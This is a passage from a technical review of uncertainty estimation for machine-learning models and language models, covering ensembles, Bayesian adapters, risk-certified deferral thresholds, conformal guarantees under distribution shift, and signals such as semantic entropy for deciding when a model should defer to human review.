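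Kirsch hypothesizes that a large network works like a large ensemble, with its wide layers averaging over many units much as an ensemble averages over its members. Five large networks would then resemble five large ensembles, whose averages hardly differ.

The averaging effect is a mathematical fact for explicit ensembles, and Kirsch demonstrated it with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. He regrouped the same networks into 12 pairs, 8 groups of three and so on, up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on photographs of house numbers fell, and the AUROC for detecting those photographs slowly declined. Some of that decline may instead come from a noisier estimate of the disagreement between groups, because larger groups left fewer to compare.

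The evidence is more mixed for single large networks. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten simple networks on handwritten digits and varied the networks' width. As width increased, accuracy stayed about the same, but mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing. The uncertainty scores kept their order as they shrank, and the AUROC for detecting the clothing rose slightly. Kirsch cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection got markedly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

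A builder who upgrades to a larger model can't reuse the old threshold when the uncertainty scores shrink, even if they still rank inputs in the same order. If familiar inputs score about 0.01 and unfamiliar ones about 0.10, a threshold of 0.05 separates them. If the larger model divides every score by ten, AUROC is unchanged, but every input now falls below the old threshold and is accepted.

Exact Bayesian inference doesn't imply this collapse. D'Angelo and Henning analysed infinitely wide networks and found that the posterior variance stayed above zero away from the data. If Kirsch is right, the problem comes from using disagreement between trained networks as a substitute for the posterior. A function-space prior might help, because it specifies how large the spread should be at the context points, but no one seems to have tested this on large models.

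Kirsch also tried to recover the lost diversity. He extracted ten overlapping sub-networks from one wide digit classifier by learning which weights to keep, rewarding sub-networks that fitted the training data and differed from one another. Their mutual information came close to that of ten separately trained networks. But the sub-networks' predictive entropy detected images of clothing less well than the original network's entropy did, so the method would not have helped anyone already using entropy.

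For large image models trained on ImageNet, Kirsch used a simpler method. These models normally average their features over all parts of an image before classifying it. He removed that step, classified each part separately, and treated the parts as ensemble members. With ResNet models, rejecting images on which the parts disagreed raised accuracy on the rest more than rejecting by the original model's entropy did. However, calibration was worse, and adjusting the temperature removed much of the advantage. Kirsch calls the results mixed but promising. Parts of a familiar image can also disagree harmlessly, for example when one shows a dog and another only grass. None of his main experiments used a language model.

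Another option is to train ensemble members to differ. *Soft Specialists* (Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan, 2026) attaches several LoRA adapters to one frozen language model and gives each training example more influence on the adapters that already predict it well. A constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect. If two adapters give an example's correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their shares of the influence are nearly equal when $\alpha$ is close to 0, 75% and 25% at $\alpha = 0.5$, and 90% and 10% at $\alpha = 1$. The adapters can then specialise where the training data conflict, so there is good reason to expect them to disagree about contested questions, but no particular reason to expect disagreement on inputs unlike anything in training.

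### Unfamiliar compared with what?

A retinal classifier trained from scratch has one training set, so a scan is unfamiliar if it is unlike that set. A fine-tuned language model has both pretraining and fine-tuning data, and an input can be familiar from one but not the other. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on questions about eyes, a question about a heart drug is far from the fine-tuning data but may be familiar from pretraining. The posterior over an adapter reflects only distance from the fine-tuning data. Samplawski and colleagues consider fine-tuning on one quiz and evaluating on another a poor OOD test, because the results depend mostly on what the model learned in pretraining.

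Measuring unfamiliarity relative to pretraining is harder still because the training data is typically unavailable, even for supposedly open language models, as Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) note in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. A Laplace approximation over all the weights therefore requires estimating the curvature from substitute text, which can distort the result. Suppose one weight matters only for medicine and another only for law. Each has prior precision 1, each relevant example adds 1 to the precision, and pretraining included 99 examples of each subject. Both weights should then have a variance of 0.01. If the substitute text has 99 medical examples and no legal ones, the estimated variance is still 0.01 for the medical weight but 1 for the legal weight, so the model looks a hundred times more uncertain about law than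 it should.

Grünefeld and colleagues measured this distortion in a small language model trained to sort messages from 20 online discussion groups. They computed the uncertainty once with the full training data and again with messages from a single subject area. When they used only messages about computing, the uncertainty on computing messages was far too low relative to the other subjects. Each of the single-subject substitutes had the same bias towards its own subject. Adding subjects usually reduced the bias, but not always, and a builder who can't see the real training data can't tell which mixture is safe. The substitutes preserved the ranking of messages by uncertainty better than the uncertainty values themselves, with rank correlations to the full calculation of at least 0.92.

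Their alternative ignores the data and gives every weight the same variance. The uncertainty about an output is then

$$g(x)^\top I\, g(x) = \|g(x)\|^2$$

the squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights, which takes one forward and one backward pass. In the discussion-group test, this preserved the ranking better than any single-subject substitute, with a correlation of 0.979.

Apart from the factor $\theta$, this is the same expression as the prior variance in Prior Predictive Matching. It measures how much the answer would change if all the weights shifted slightly at random, without accounting for how much the data constrain them. That may be why its usefulness varies so much. Combined with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, it predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.63 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but it was close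 to chance on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall.

Since deferral should depend on the chance of error, a builder may not need to know what was in the pretraining data. A more practical test is whether an input resembles the cases on which somebody has checked the model's answers. The builder can inspect those cases, which can include inputs far from the fine-tuning data.

### What each signal costs

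The times below are relative to one pass through a model with an ordinary adapter. They come from measurements by Lin and colleagues on a 7-billion-parameter model. The Gym sets the number of passes to ten.

| Method | Memory when answering | Passes per query | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One model | 1 | Class probabilities and labelled validation data |
| Last-layer Laplace | One model and a small covariance | 1, plus extra computation (1.9 times the time) | Weights and fine-tuning data |
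| Laplace-LoRA | Grows steeply with model size | 1, plus sensitivities (4.4 times the time) | Weights and fine-tuning data |
| Dropout, BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB | About one model | 10 | Weights and fine-tuning data |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | One model and ten adapters | 10 | Weights and fine-tuning data |
| Bayesian-LoRA | About one model | 2 to 4 (1.5 to 2.8 times the time) | Weights and fine-tuning data |
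| Squared gradient norm | One model, plus room for a backward pass | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights |
| FS-EB, untested at this scale | One model | 1 | Weights, fine-tuning data and context inputs |

An ensemble of adapters takes much less memory than an ensemble of full models. At two bytes per weight, a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes, and ten separate copies would take 140. Ten adapters with 4.5 million weights each add only 0.09 gigabytes to a single copy. They don't save time, because each adapter still needs its own pass through the whole model.

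Lin and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA needed almost no more memory than ordinary LoRA during training. But the Gym found that during prediction, its memory use grew much faster with model size than any other method's. A builder should therefore measure peak memory use while the model is answering queries.

A system can reduce its average computation by running the extra passes only when the first pass gives an uncertain answer. This saves most of the computation if most queries are easy. But the system then never rechecks a confident answer, and catching confident mistakes is the main reason to run the extra passes.

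Every method in the table except temperature scaling requires the model's weights. A builder who can access a model only through a provider's interface is limited to temperature scaling, which works only if the interface returns probabilities.

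## Setting the threshold for deferral

Whichever signal a system uses, someone has to choose the score above which it defers. The usual procedure takes that value from labelled cases:

1. Set aside labelled cases like those the system will receive, leaving them out of training, tuning and temperature scaling.
2. Run the finished model on them, and record each case's uncertainty score and whether the answer was right.
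3. Sort the cases from most to least certain. For each possible threshold, compute coverage and selective risk, and plot one against the other.
4. Decide what selective risk is tolerable, ideally before looking at the plot.
5. Choose the threshold with the highest coverage whose risk stays below that level, allowing for sampling error.
6. After deployment, keep checking a random sample of the answers that the model gives without review.

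Sampling error in step 5 can change the choice considerably. Suppose 1,000 held-out cases give these results at three thresholds, with upper bounds on the true risk that hold together with 95% confidence:

| Coverage | Errors among accepted cases | Selective risk | Upper bound on the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 500 | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 20 of 800 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| 95% | 38 of 950 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

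If the tolerable risk is 3%, a builder could choose 80% coverage based on the measured risk. But the true risk at that threshold could be as high as 4.0%, so a cautious builder would settle for 50% coverage or label more cases.

### Two guarantees and their assumptions

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this procedure into an algorithm. It searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ steps for $m$ labelled cases, or 10 steps for 1,000. If a threshold accepts $n$ cases and $e$ of the answers are wrong, the upper bound $b$ on its selective risk solves

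$$\sum_{j=0}^{e}\binom{n}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. For example, with no errors in 100 accepted cases and a right-hand side of 0.05, $b$ is 3.0%. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ allows for the number of thresholds the search tries.

With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the labelled cases, the true selective risk is no higher than the bound. This guarantee requires the labelled and deployed cases to be independent draws from the same distribution, and the model and its score to be fixed beforehand. It holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score reduces coverage or leaves the bound far above the target.

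Geifman and El-Yaniv asked for a risk of at most 1% on CIFAR-10, using about 5,000 labelled images and $\delta = 0.001$. The chosen threshold gave a risk of 0.92% at 78.6% coverage on separate test images. When they allowed a risk of 5%, coverage rose to 96.0%.

A builder with few labels may be unable to certify any useful threshold. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many accepted, labelled cases it takes to have an 80% chance of certifying, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 10%. If the true risk is 5%, it takes 179 cases. Certifying 50 patient groups separately at that risk takes 450 cases per group, which rises to 13,407 per group if the true risk in each is 9%. The number of cases needed therefore depends much more on the margin between the true risk and the tolerable one than on the number of groups.

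Conformal risk control is a different route to a guarantee. It comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. Let $\lambda$ be how strict the threshold is, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ the average loss on $n$ labelled cases, and $B$ the largest possible loss. The method picks the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

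The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\alpha$, provided two conditions hold. The labelled cases and the next one must be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order, as with independent draws from one distribution. The loss on each case must also never rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

Selective risk breaks the second condition because a stricter threshold can increase it. If a model accepts ten cases and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%. A stricter threshold that removes five of the correct answers raises it to 20%. The method can instead control the share of all cases that the model answers incorrectly, which a stricter threshold cannot increase. With 999 labelled cases and $\alpha = 0.02$, the method requires $(e+1)/1000 \le 0.02$, so the threshold may let through at most $e = 19$ errors. But a limit of 2% of all cases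 allows errors in 2.5% of answers at 80% coverage and 5% at 40% coverage.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to selective risk itself. The extension works if leaving out any one labelled case barely moves the threshold, because the risk can then exceed its target only slightly. In a test with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.006. That estimate comes from resampling the labelled cases and has not yet been proved valid.

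Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds for nearly every labelled set that a builder might draw, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over those sets. An unlucky set can therefore produce a conformal threshold whose risk is above the target. A clinic that calibrates once and then runs for a year should probably prefer Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee.

### How a shift breaks them

Suppose a retinal classifier accepts 80% of cases with a selective risk of 2%. A disease missing from its training data then appears in 10% of patients. The classifier is always wrong about these patients, but it accepts 60% of them because their uncertainty falls below the deferral threshold. Accepted cases from familiar patients now make up 72% of all cases, and 2% of those are wrong, which is 1.44% of all cases. Accepted cases of the new disease add another 6%, all of them wrong. Selective risk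 has risen to 7.44/78, or 9.5%.

The binomial bound doesn't help when the patient population changes, because it describes the error rate among accepted cases from the old population and stays the same after the change. The conformal guarantee fails because the next patient is no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones. The share of cases that the model answers wrongly rises from 1.6% to 7.4%, whatever $\alpha$ the builder chose.

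If the labelled cases are independent draws from one distribution and the next case comes from another, the expected loss can exceed $\alpha$ by at most $B$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the example that distance is 0.10, so the excess can't be more than 10 percentage points. A clinic that wanted 2% is therefore guaranteed only that its expected loss won't exceed 12%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove a more general bound, but it adds up the distances for all $n$ labelled cases and quickly becomes uninformative.

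*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) offers a guarantee that covers selective risk and the acceptance rate together, but like most newer guarantees, it does not claim robustness to distribution shift.

A shift can also spoil the ranking of cases, and then no new threshold will restore the old coverage at the old risk. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared selective accuracy with what a perfect ranking of the same model's answers would achieve. The gap widened with more severe corruption of CIFAR-10 images and was also wider on lymph-node images from a new hospital. Temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but hardly narrowed the gap in the paper's tests on familiar images, whereas deep ensembles did narrow it. In an extreme case, such as Mardhani's classifier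 on its second dataset, the builder needs a different score or model.

### Base rates and review capacity

Even if the threshold and the patient population stay the same, the rarity of OOD inputs limits how likely a flagged case is to be OOD. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are OOD, and the threshold accepts 95% of the other 9,900. The table compares an OOD miss rate of 60%, roughly what Li and colleagues found for common scores, with one of 5%.

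| Miss rate | OOD cases caught | OOD cases accepted | Ordinary cases flagged | Share of flags that are OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 60 | 495 | about 7% |
| 5% | 95 | 5 | 495 | about 16% |

The better detector catches more than twice as many OOD cases and adds little to the reviewers' workload. At ten minutes per review, its 590 flags take 98 hours, compared with 89 hours for the other detector's 535. But five in six of its flags are still ordinary cases, and catching every OOD case at this threshold would only raise the OOD share of flags to 17%. For half the flags to be OOD, the detector would have to catch the same 95 OOD cases while flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

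Review capacity, rather than a statistical criterion, may determine the threshold. If the clinic can review only 200 of the 10,000 cases, the threshold has to accept about 98% of ordinary cases, and more OOD cases will be accepted without review. The builder should then calculate the selective risk at the coverage the clinic's review capacity allows. If that risk is too high, the options are more reviewers, a better model or a narrower task.

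Some of the ordinary flags are useful, since the model is more likely to be wrong on its most uncertain cases. Even if none were, the reviews could still be worth their cost. With the costs used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, 5 for a review and 100 for an error, 535 reviews cost 2,675, while catching 40 wrong answers saves 4,000, assuming that the reviewers get them right. This calculation leaves out the effect of so many false alarms on reviewers' attention.

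A builder also has to plan for OOD inputs becoming common. If half of the 10,000 cases come from an unfamiliar population, the better detector flags 4,750 of those and 250 of the others, for a total of 5,000, which is more than eight times the usual queue. Without a rule for this situation, either patients will be left waiting or somebody will be tempted to loosen the threshold just when many inputs are unfamiliar. It is safer to suspend automatic answers for the affected site, if the site can cope without them.

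### Reweighting the old labels

If the new population contains the same kinds of case in different proportions, the builder can reuse the old labels by giving each a weight:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

Suppose 80% of the labelled scans are clear and 20% are blurred, and the model's error rate is 2% on clear scans and 10% on blurred ones. The overall error rate is 3.6%. At a new site, half the scans are blurred, so clear scans get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and blurred ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate is 6%, which is correct for the new site even though no scans there have been labelled.

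Angelopoulos and colleagues build these weights into conformal risk control. For a new case $x$, the method picks the least strict setting for which

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)L_i(\lambda) + w(x)B}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on labelled case $i$. The guarantee then holds at the new site, provided that the weights are correct and that a given input has the same chance of each label at both sites. When the weights are unknown, a builder can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones.

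Large weights make the result depend on few labelled cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that they require more calibration data, and that capping them generally biases the estimated risk. Reweighting cannot help with a new disease, where deferral matters most, because none of the labelled cases include it.

Certifying a threshold can also take far more data when the weights must be estimated than when they are known. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied a method that approves a threshold only if it can certify both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage at the new site. Across 1,024 synthetic settings, it could certify a threshold in 583 with the true weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. In one setting, the version with estimated weights needed 64 times as much data to certify reliably, although the two versions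 also differed in other ways. Neither version certified a threshold that violated the risk or coverage limit.

Their test on real data suggests that refusing to approve any threshold can be the right result. Language models answered questions about news articles, with calibration data from questions about Wikipedia passages. The requirement was to answer at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% of the answers wrong. A simple baseline with no formal guarantee nearly always approved a threshold for Llama-3-8B, and 27.8% of the answers it let through were wrong. The certified method refused in all 2,000 runs, half with Llama and half with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Using the labels for the news questions afterwards, Liu and colleagues estimated that Llama could answer only 5% of the questions at the required error rate and DeepSeek only 21%, so better weights wouldn't have enabled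 either system to meet the requirement.

A simpler correction works when only the proportions of the classes change. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) gives the example of an epidemic, which makes a disease more common without changing its symptoms. The correction multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new proportion to the old one, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a disease affected 10% of patients in the training data and now affects 30%. If the model gave a scan a disease probability of 0.04, the correction would raise it to 0.14. Under a 5% error limit, the model would answer "healthy" before the correction and defer after it.

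This correction needs calibrated probabilities and a way to estimate the new proportions from unlabelled cases. It also needs each disease to look the same as before, so a new camera can invalidate it.

### Using labels from the new site

When nobody knows how the population has changed, a builder needs new labels. A small random sample is enough for a rough check of the existing threshold. If 100 accepted cases at the new site contain no errors, the true selective risk is below 3.0% with 95% confidence. If they contain five errors, it could be as high as about 10%. The sample must be random, because the error rate on accepted cases can't be estimated from the cases the model deferred.

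Labels can also improve the model and its score. *ASPEST* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) selects a few unlabelled cases from the new domain for people to label, then fine-tunes the model on them. It combines the predictions of several versions of the model saved during fine-tuning and uses the results as extra labels. For a digit classifier moved from handwriting to photographs of house numbers, 100 labels gave an area under the accuracy–coverage curve of 88.8%, compared with 79.4% for earlier methods. Because the selection favours informative cases, the builder still needs a separate random sample to set the threshold.

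Priye and colleagues compared reweighting with relabelling. They trained classifiers on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, and set thresholds for a selective risk of at most 10%. Then they either raised the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30% or turned some confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs.

| Change | Response | Selective risk | Coverage |
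|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests out of scope | Exact weights | 6.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Estimated weights | 13.3% | 68.7% |
| 5% of confident correct answers become errors | New labels | 8.7% | 51.7% |
| 10% of confident correct answers become errors | New labels | No threshold certified | 0% |

When 30% of requests were out of scope and the threshold was unchanged, selective risk was 24.7%. Reweighting brought it back under the limit with exact weights, but not with estimated ones. Reweighting couldn't correct for the second kind of change, because the inputs looked the same as before. New labels helped while that change was small, but nearly half the requests were deferred.

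### Moving the threshold as answers come in

An adaptive threshold needs no description of the shift at all. The system defers when the uncertainty score exceeds $t$, and after each checked case it updates

$$t \leftarrow t - \eta(\ell - \alpha)$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the model answered wrongly and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and $\eta = 0.01$, an error lowers $t$ by 0.0098, and any other result raises it by 0.0002. The threshold stays level when there are 49 other results for every error, which is an error rate of 2%. Gibbs and Candès introduced this kind of update in 2021 for conformal prediction sets.

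The method requires correct answers promptly for a random sample of cases, instead of a model of the shift. Getting them is feasible for a sales forecast but much harder for a diagnosis that takes two years to confirm. The method's guarantee also applies only to the long-run average. If errors surge after a camera change, the threshold will become stricter, but only after patients have received the wrong answers.

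### Testing a batch instead of a case

A shift may be obvious in a batch of inputs even when no single input looks odd. Suppose familiar scans have uncertainty scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. One scan with a score of 0.23 is unremarkable. But the mean of 400 familiar scans has a standard error of 0.005, so a batch of 400 with a mean of 0.23 is six standard errors above the familiar mean.

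Such a test needs a reference set of familiar inputs and a choice of what to compare, but no labels. The builder should compare more than the uncertainty score, because a network that is confident about strange inputs will give them ordinary scores. Comparing image quality would have distinguished Tang's cameras. At the rates Tang reported, a batch of 500 Nikon photographs would contain about 93 of inadequate quality, compared with 44 in a Canon batch, a difference of more than seven standard deviations.

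The clinic could not have decided what to do from that alarm alone, because the new camera made haemorrhage harder to detect but not diabetic retinopathy. The best response to an alarm is therefore to label a random sample from the new batch, and to suspend automatic answers in the meantime if errors would be serious. Repeated tests also produce false alarms, about three or four a year for a daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate.

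Tests on inputs can't detect a change in the right answers when the inputs stay the same. The monitor needs labels to detect such a change, and even then it can be slow. In the CLINC experiment, a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. The system may have answered many cases at the higher risk by the time the monitor detects the change.

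### Inputs chosen to keep the score low

All these methods assume that nobody is choosing inputs to get past the threshold, but someone who gains from an automatic approval, such as a person filing a false insurance claim, may do so.

Bayesian uncertainty offers little protection against inputs altered to mislead it. *Attacking Bayes* (2024) tested networks on a mix of familiar and OOD images after altering the OOD ones in this way. OOD detection deteriorated significantly for every method, including Monte Carlo dropout, FSVI and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo approximates the true posterior closely, so the weakness can't come only from crude approximations. FSVI's prior over functions didn't prevent it either. A network that behaves well at the context points can still behave badly on other inputs, and an attacker can search for those.

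The statistical guarantees don't cover inputs chosen to defeat the threshold, because these aren't exchangeable with the labelled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version of conformal risk control that replaces each loss with the worst loss over a stated set of changes to the input. The guarantee covers only those changes, and the builder has to compute the worst loss. A batch test may also miss the altered inputs if there are few of them.

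A builder who expects such inputs needs checks that don't depend on the score, and random audits are the simplest. If reviewers examine a random 2% of accepted cases, someone who gets 50 altered inputs accepted has a 64% chance of having at least one examined. High-value decisions can go to a human reviewer whatever the score.

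## When a language model or agent should ask for help

A retinal classifier's class probabilities can serve as the score that a threshold needs, because they cover every answer the classifier can give. A language model that writes free text has no fixed list of answers, and an agent (a language model that uses tools to carry out a task) may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. Researchers have developed several signals for these cases, most of which take less work to set up than a posterior over weights. These signals catch many errors, but the most popular ones miss any error that the model makes every time.

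### Why class probabilities don't carry over

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a fifty-token answer 0.005, although the longer answer may be no more doubtful. Averaging the log probability over the tokens removes most of this effect. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) notes that this adjustment has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

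Variation in wording is a harder problem. Suppose a model names the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris", with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The entropy over these wordings is 1.08 nats (about 1.56 bits), but the entropy over meanings is zero because all three answers mean the same thing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) makes the same point about token probabilities in general, which mix variation in language with doubt about the answer.

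An agent's errors also build up across steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently with probability 0.98, the task succeeds only 67% of the time. The score at the last step may not reflect this. Suppose an agent looks up a patient's weight, with a 10% chance of finding the wrong one, and then calculates a dose correctly 99% of the time. The calculation looks almost certain, but the dose is right only 89% of the time.

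### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues deal with wording by measuring entropy over meanings:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Take the share of answers in each group and compute the entropy of those shares.

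If the ten answers fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, the semantic entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy would be zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they all meant different things. The main version of the method weights each answer by its token probabilities. The version above only counts answers, so it works even when a provider's interface returns only text, and it performed about as well as the main version.

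Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy over wordings scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, and reading off the probability of "true", scored 0.698.

The grouping can be too strict. When a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method put the two dates in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Longer texts need an extra stage, because two biographies of one person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split these texts into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy on those questions.

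The method targets confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a different one. The paper states that the method doesn't cover errors a model learned from bad training data and repeats consistently.

### Stated confidence, probes and other models

A builder can also prompt the model to give a probability that its answer is right. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) points out that this works for any model, including commercial ones with closed internals, but relies on the model's self-knowledge. Whether it beats semantic entropy depends on the dataset. On one dataset in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a broad benchmark of uncertainty methods, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 69.9% and stated confidence had 57.7%. On a much harder dataset, semantic entropy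 had 45.9% and stated confidence had 54.7%, so neither was much better than chance (50%).

Even on the first dataset, stated confidence had the better (lower) area under the risk-coverage curve, 69.3 against 74.4, perhaps because asking the model for its confidence also changed its answers.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the numbers its layers pass to one another. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) trains one probe to predict whether the answer will be correct and another to predict whether semantic entropy will be high. Both read the hidden state just before the model starts writing, so a system could defer without generating anything. The paper then combines semantic entropy with the correctness probe's output in a logistic regression, so a prediction that the answer will be wrong can raise the risk score even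 when all ten sampled answers agree.

Probes need training data, and they can perform worse on questions unlike those they were trained on. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier on hidden states averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. The probe in *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) needs no correctness labels. It roughly matched a correctness probe on familiar questions and did substantially better on unfamiliar ones.

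The remaining signal compares different models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measure how similar a model's answers are to one another and to those of other models:

$$\text{AU} = 1 - \text{similarity within the model}, \qquad \text{TU} = 1 - \text{similarity across models}$$

The difference, $\text{EU} = \text{TU} - \text{AU}$, is their estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If a model gives the same answer every time, AU is 0. If that answer also has an average similarity of 0.3 to the other models' answers, TU and EU are both 0.7.

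The comparison was between ten answers from one model and two answers from each of five models of similar size, so both signals used ten samples. TU had the higher average AUROC on all ten tasks, with a gain of 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On short factual questions, it raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benefit for abstention was less consistent. At 80% coverage, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA but fell from 75.0% to 73.0% on TruthfulQA.

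Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was the most useful signal on tasks where the models mostly got the same questions right, rather than where they differed most. On those tasks, their answers diverged mainly when they were wrong. On summaries, where many different texts are acceptable, disagreement was a weak indicator of quality.

A variant uses less compute because the second model doesn't have to generate any text. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model scores how improbable the first model's answer is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, this score was a better signal of correctness than the first model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairings.

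### One function or many

A language model with fixed weights is a single function from a prompt to a distribution over answers, so ten sampled answers are ten draws from the same distribution. Semantic entropy therefore resembles the entropy of a single ensemble member. It contains no mutual information, because that would require a second function whose predictions could differ from the first.

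Semantic entropy can miss an error that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives a dose of 5 mg in all ten samples, but the right dose is 10 mg. Its semantic entropy is zero, and more sampling would not reveal the error. Now suppose that five functions fit the training data about equally well and each is certain of its answer, but three give 5 mg and two give 10 mg. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.67 nats, all of it mutual information, so a distribution over functions would flag the question. If all five had learned the wrong dose from the same source, however, both semantic entropy and mutual information would be zero.

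*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten resamplings. Among answers with an average probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.535 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the models' outputs contained some evidence of error that was not visible in the sampled answers.

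| Signal | What varies | Can it flag an error the model always makes? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Samples from one function | No |
| Stated confidence | Nothing, as it is another output of the same function | Only if the stated number happens to be low |
| Probe | Nothing | Yes, if it learned from similar errors |
| Disagreement between models | A handful of separately trained functions | Yes, unless the other models share the error |
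| Bayesian LoRA or an ensemble of adapters | Functions close to one pretrained model | Only if the adapters differ on the question |

Separately trained models are only a rough substitute for a posterior, because their training data overlap. But they differ in ways that adapters on one frozen model can't, which probably helps with errors from pretraining.

Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, come closer to a distribution over functions without putting a posterior on any weights. Their method is for prompts that contain labelled examples followed by a new input. It treats the model's prediction as an average over the functions that fit the examples, and estimates how much of the doubt further examples would remove:

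1. Measure the entropy of the prediction for the new input.
2. Add an imagined input to the prompt, together with a label sampled from the model.
3. Measure the entropy again, and average it over several sampled labels.
4. Search for the imagined input that reduces the average most.

If the entropy falls from 1 bit to an average of 0.3, at least 0.7 bits of the original uncertainty were epistemic. This bound holds only if the model's predictions behave like those of some Bayesian model. For example, they mustn't depend on the order of the examples. Language models often violate this condition, and Jayasekera and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging over shuffled prompts. They used the resulting estimates to detect out-of-distribution inputs in real text datasets. The method suits a classifier built from a prompt better than open questions, which come with no labelled examples.

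*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares Bayesian LoRA with signals that take less compute. Its baselines include two Laplace posteriors over adapter weights, an ensemble of five adapters, and semantic entropy from 16 sampled answers. The ensemble's scores come from the first token of the answer, whereas semantic entropy uses whole answers. First-token scoring is fair for multiple choice, where the first token is the answer. In free text, "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" start with different tokens, so a first-token score can reflect differences in wording rather than uncertainty about the answer. A poor result on free text therefore shouldn't count as evidence against the posterior itself.

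### Whether models decline to answer

A good uncertainty score doesn't help with an unanswerable question if the system never uses the score. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models respond to such questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or no known answer, and others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight when asking how much medicine to give it. A model could answer that last question consistently by always assuming the same weight, so semantic entropy might well miss the problem.

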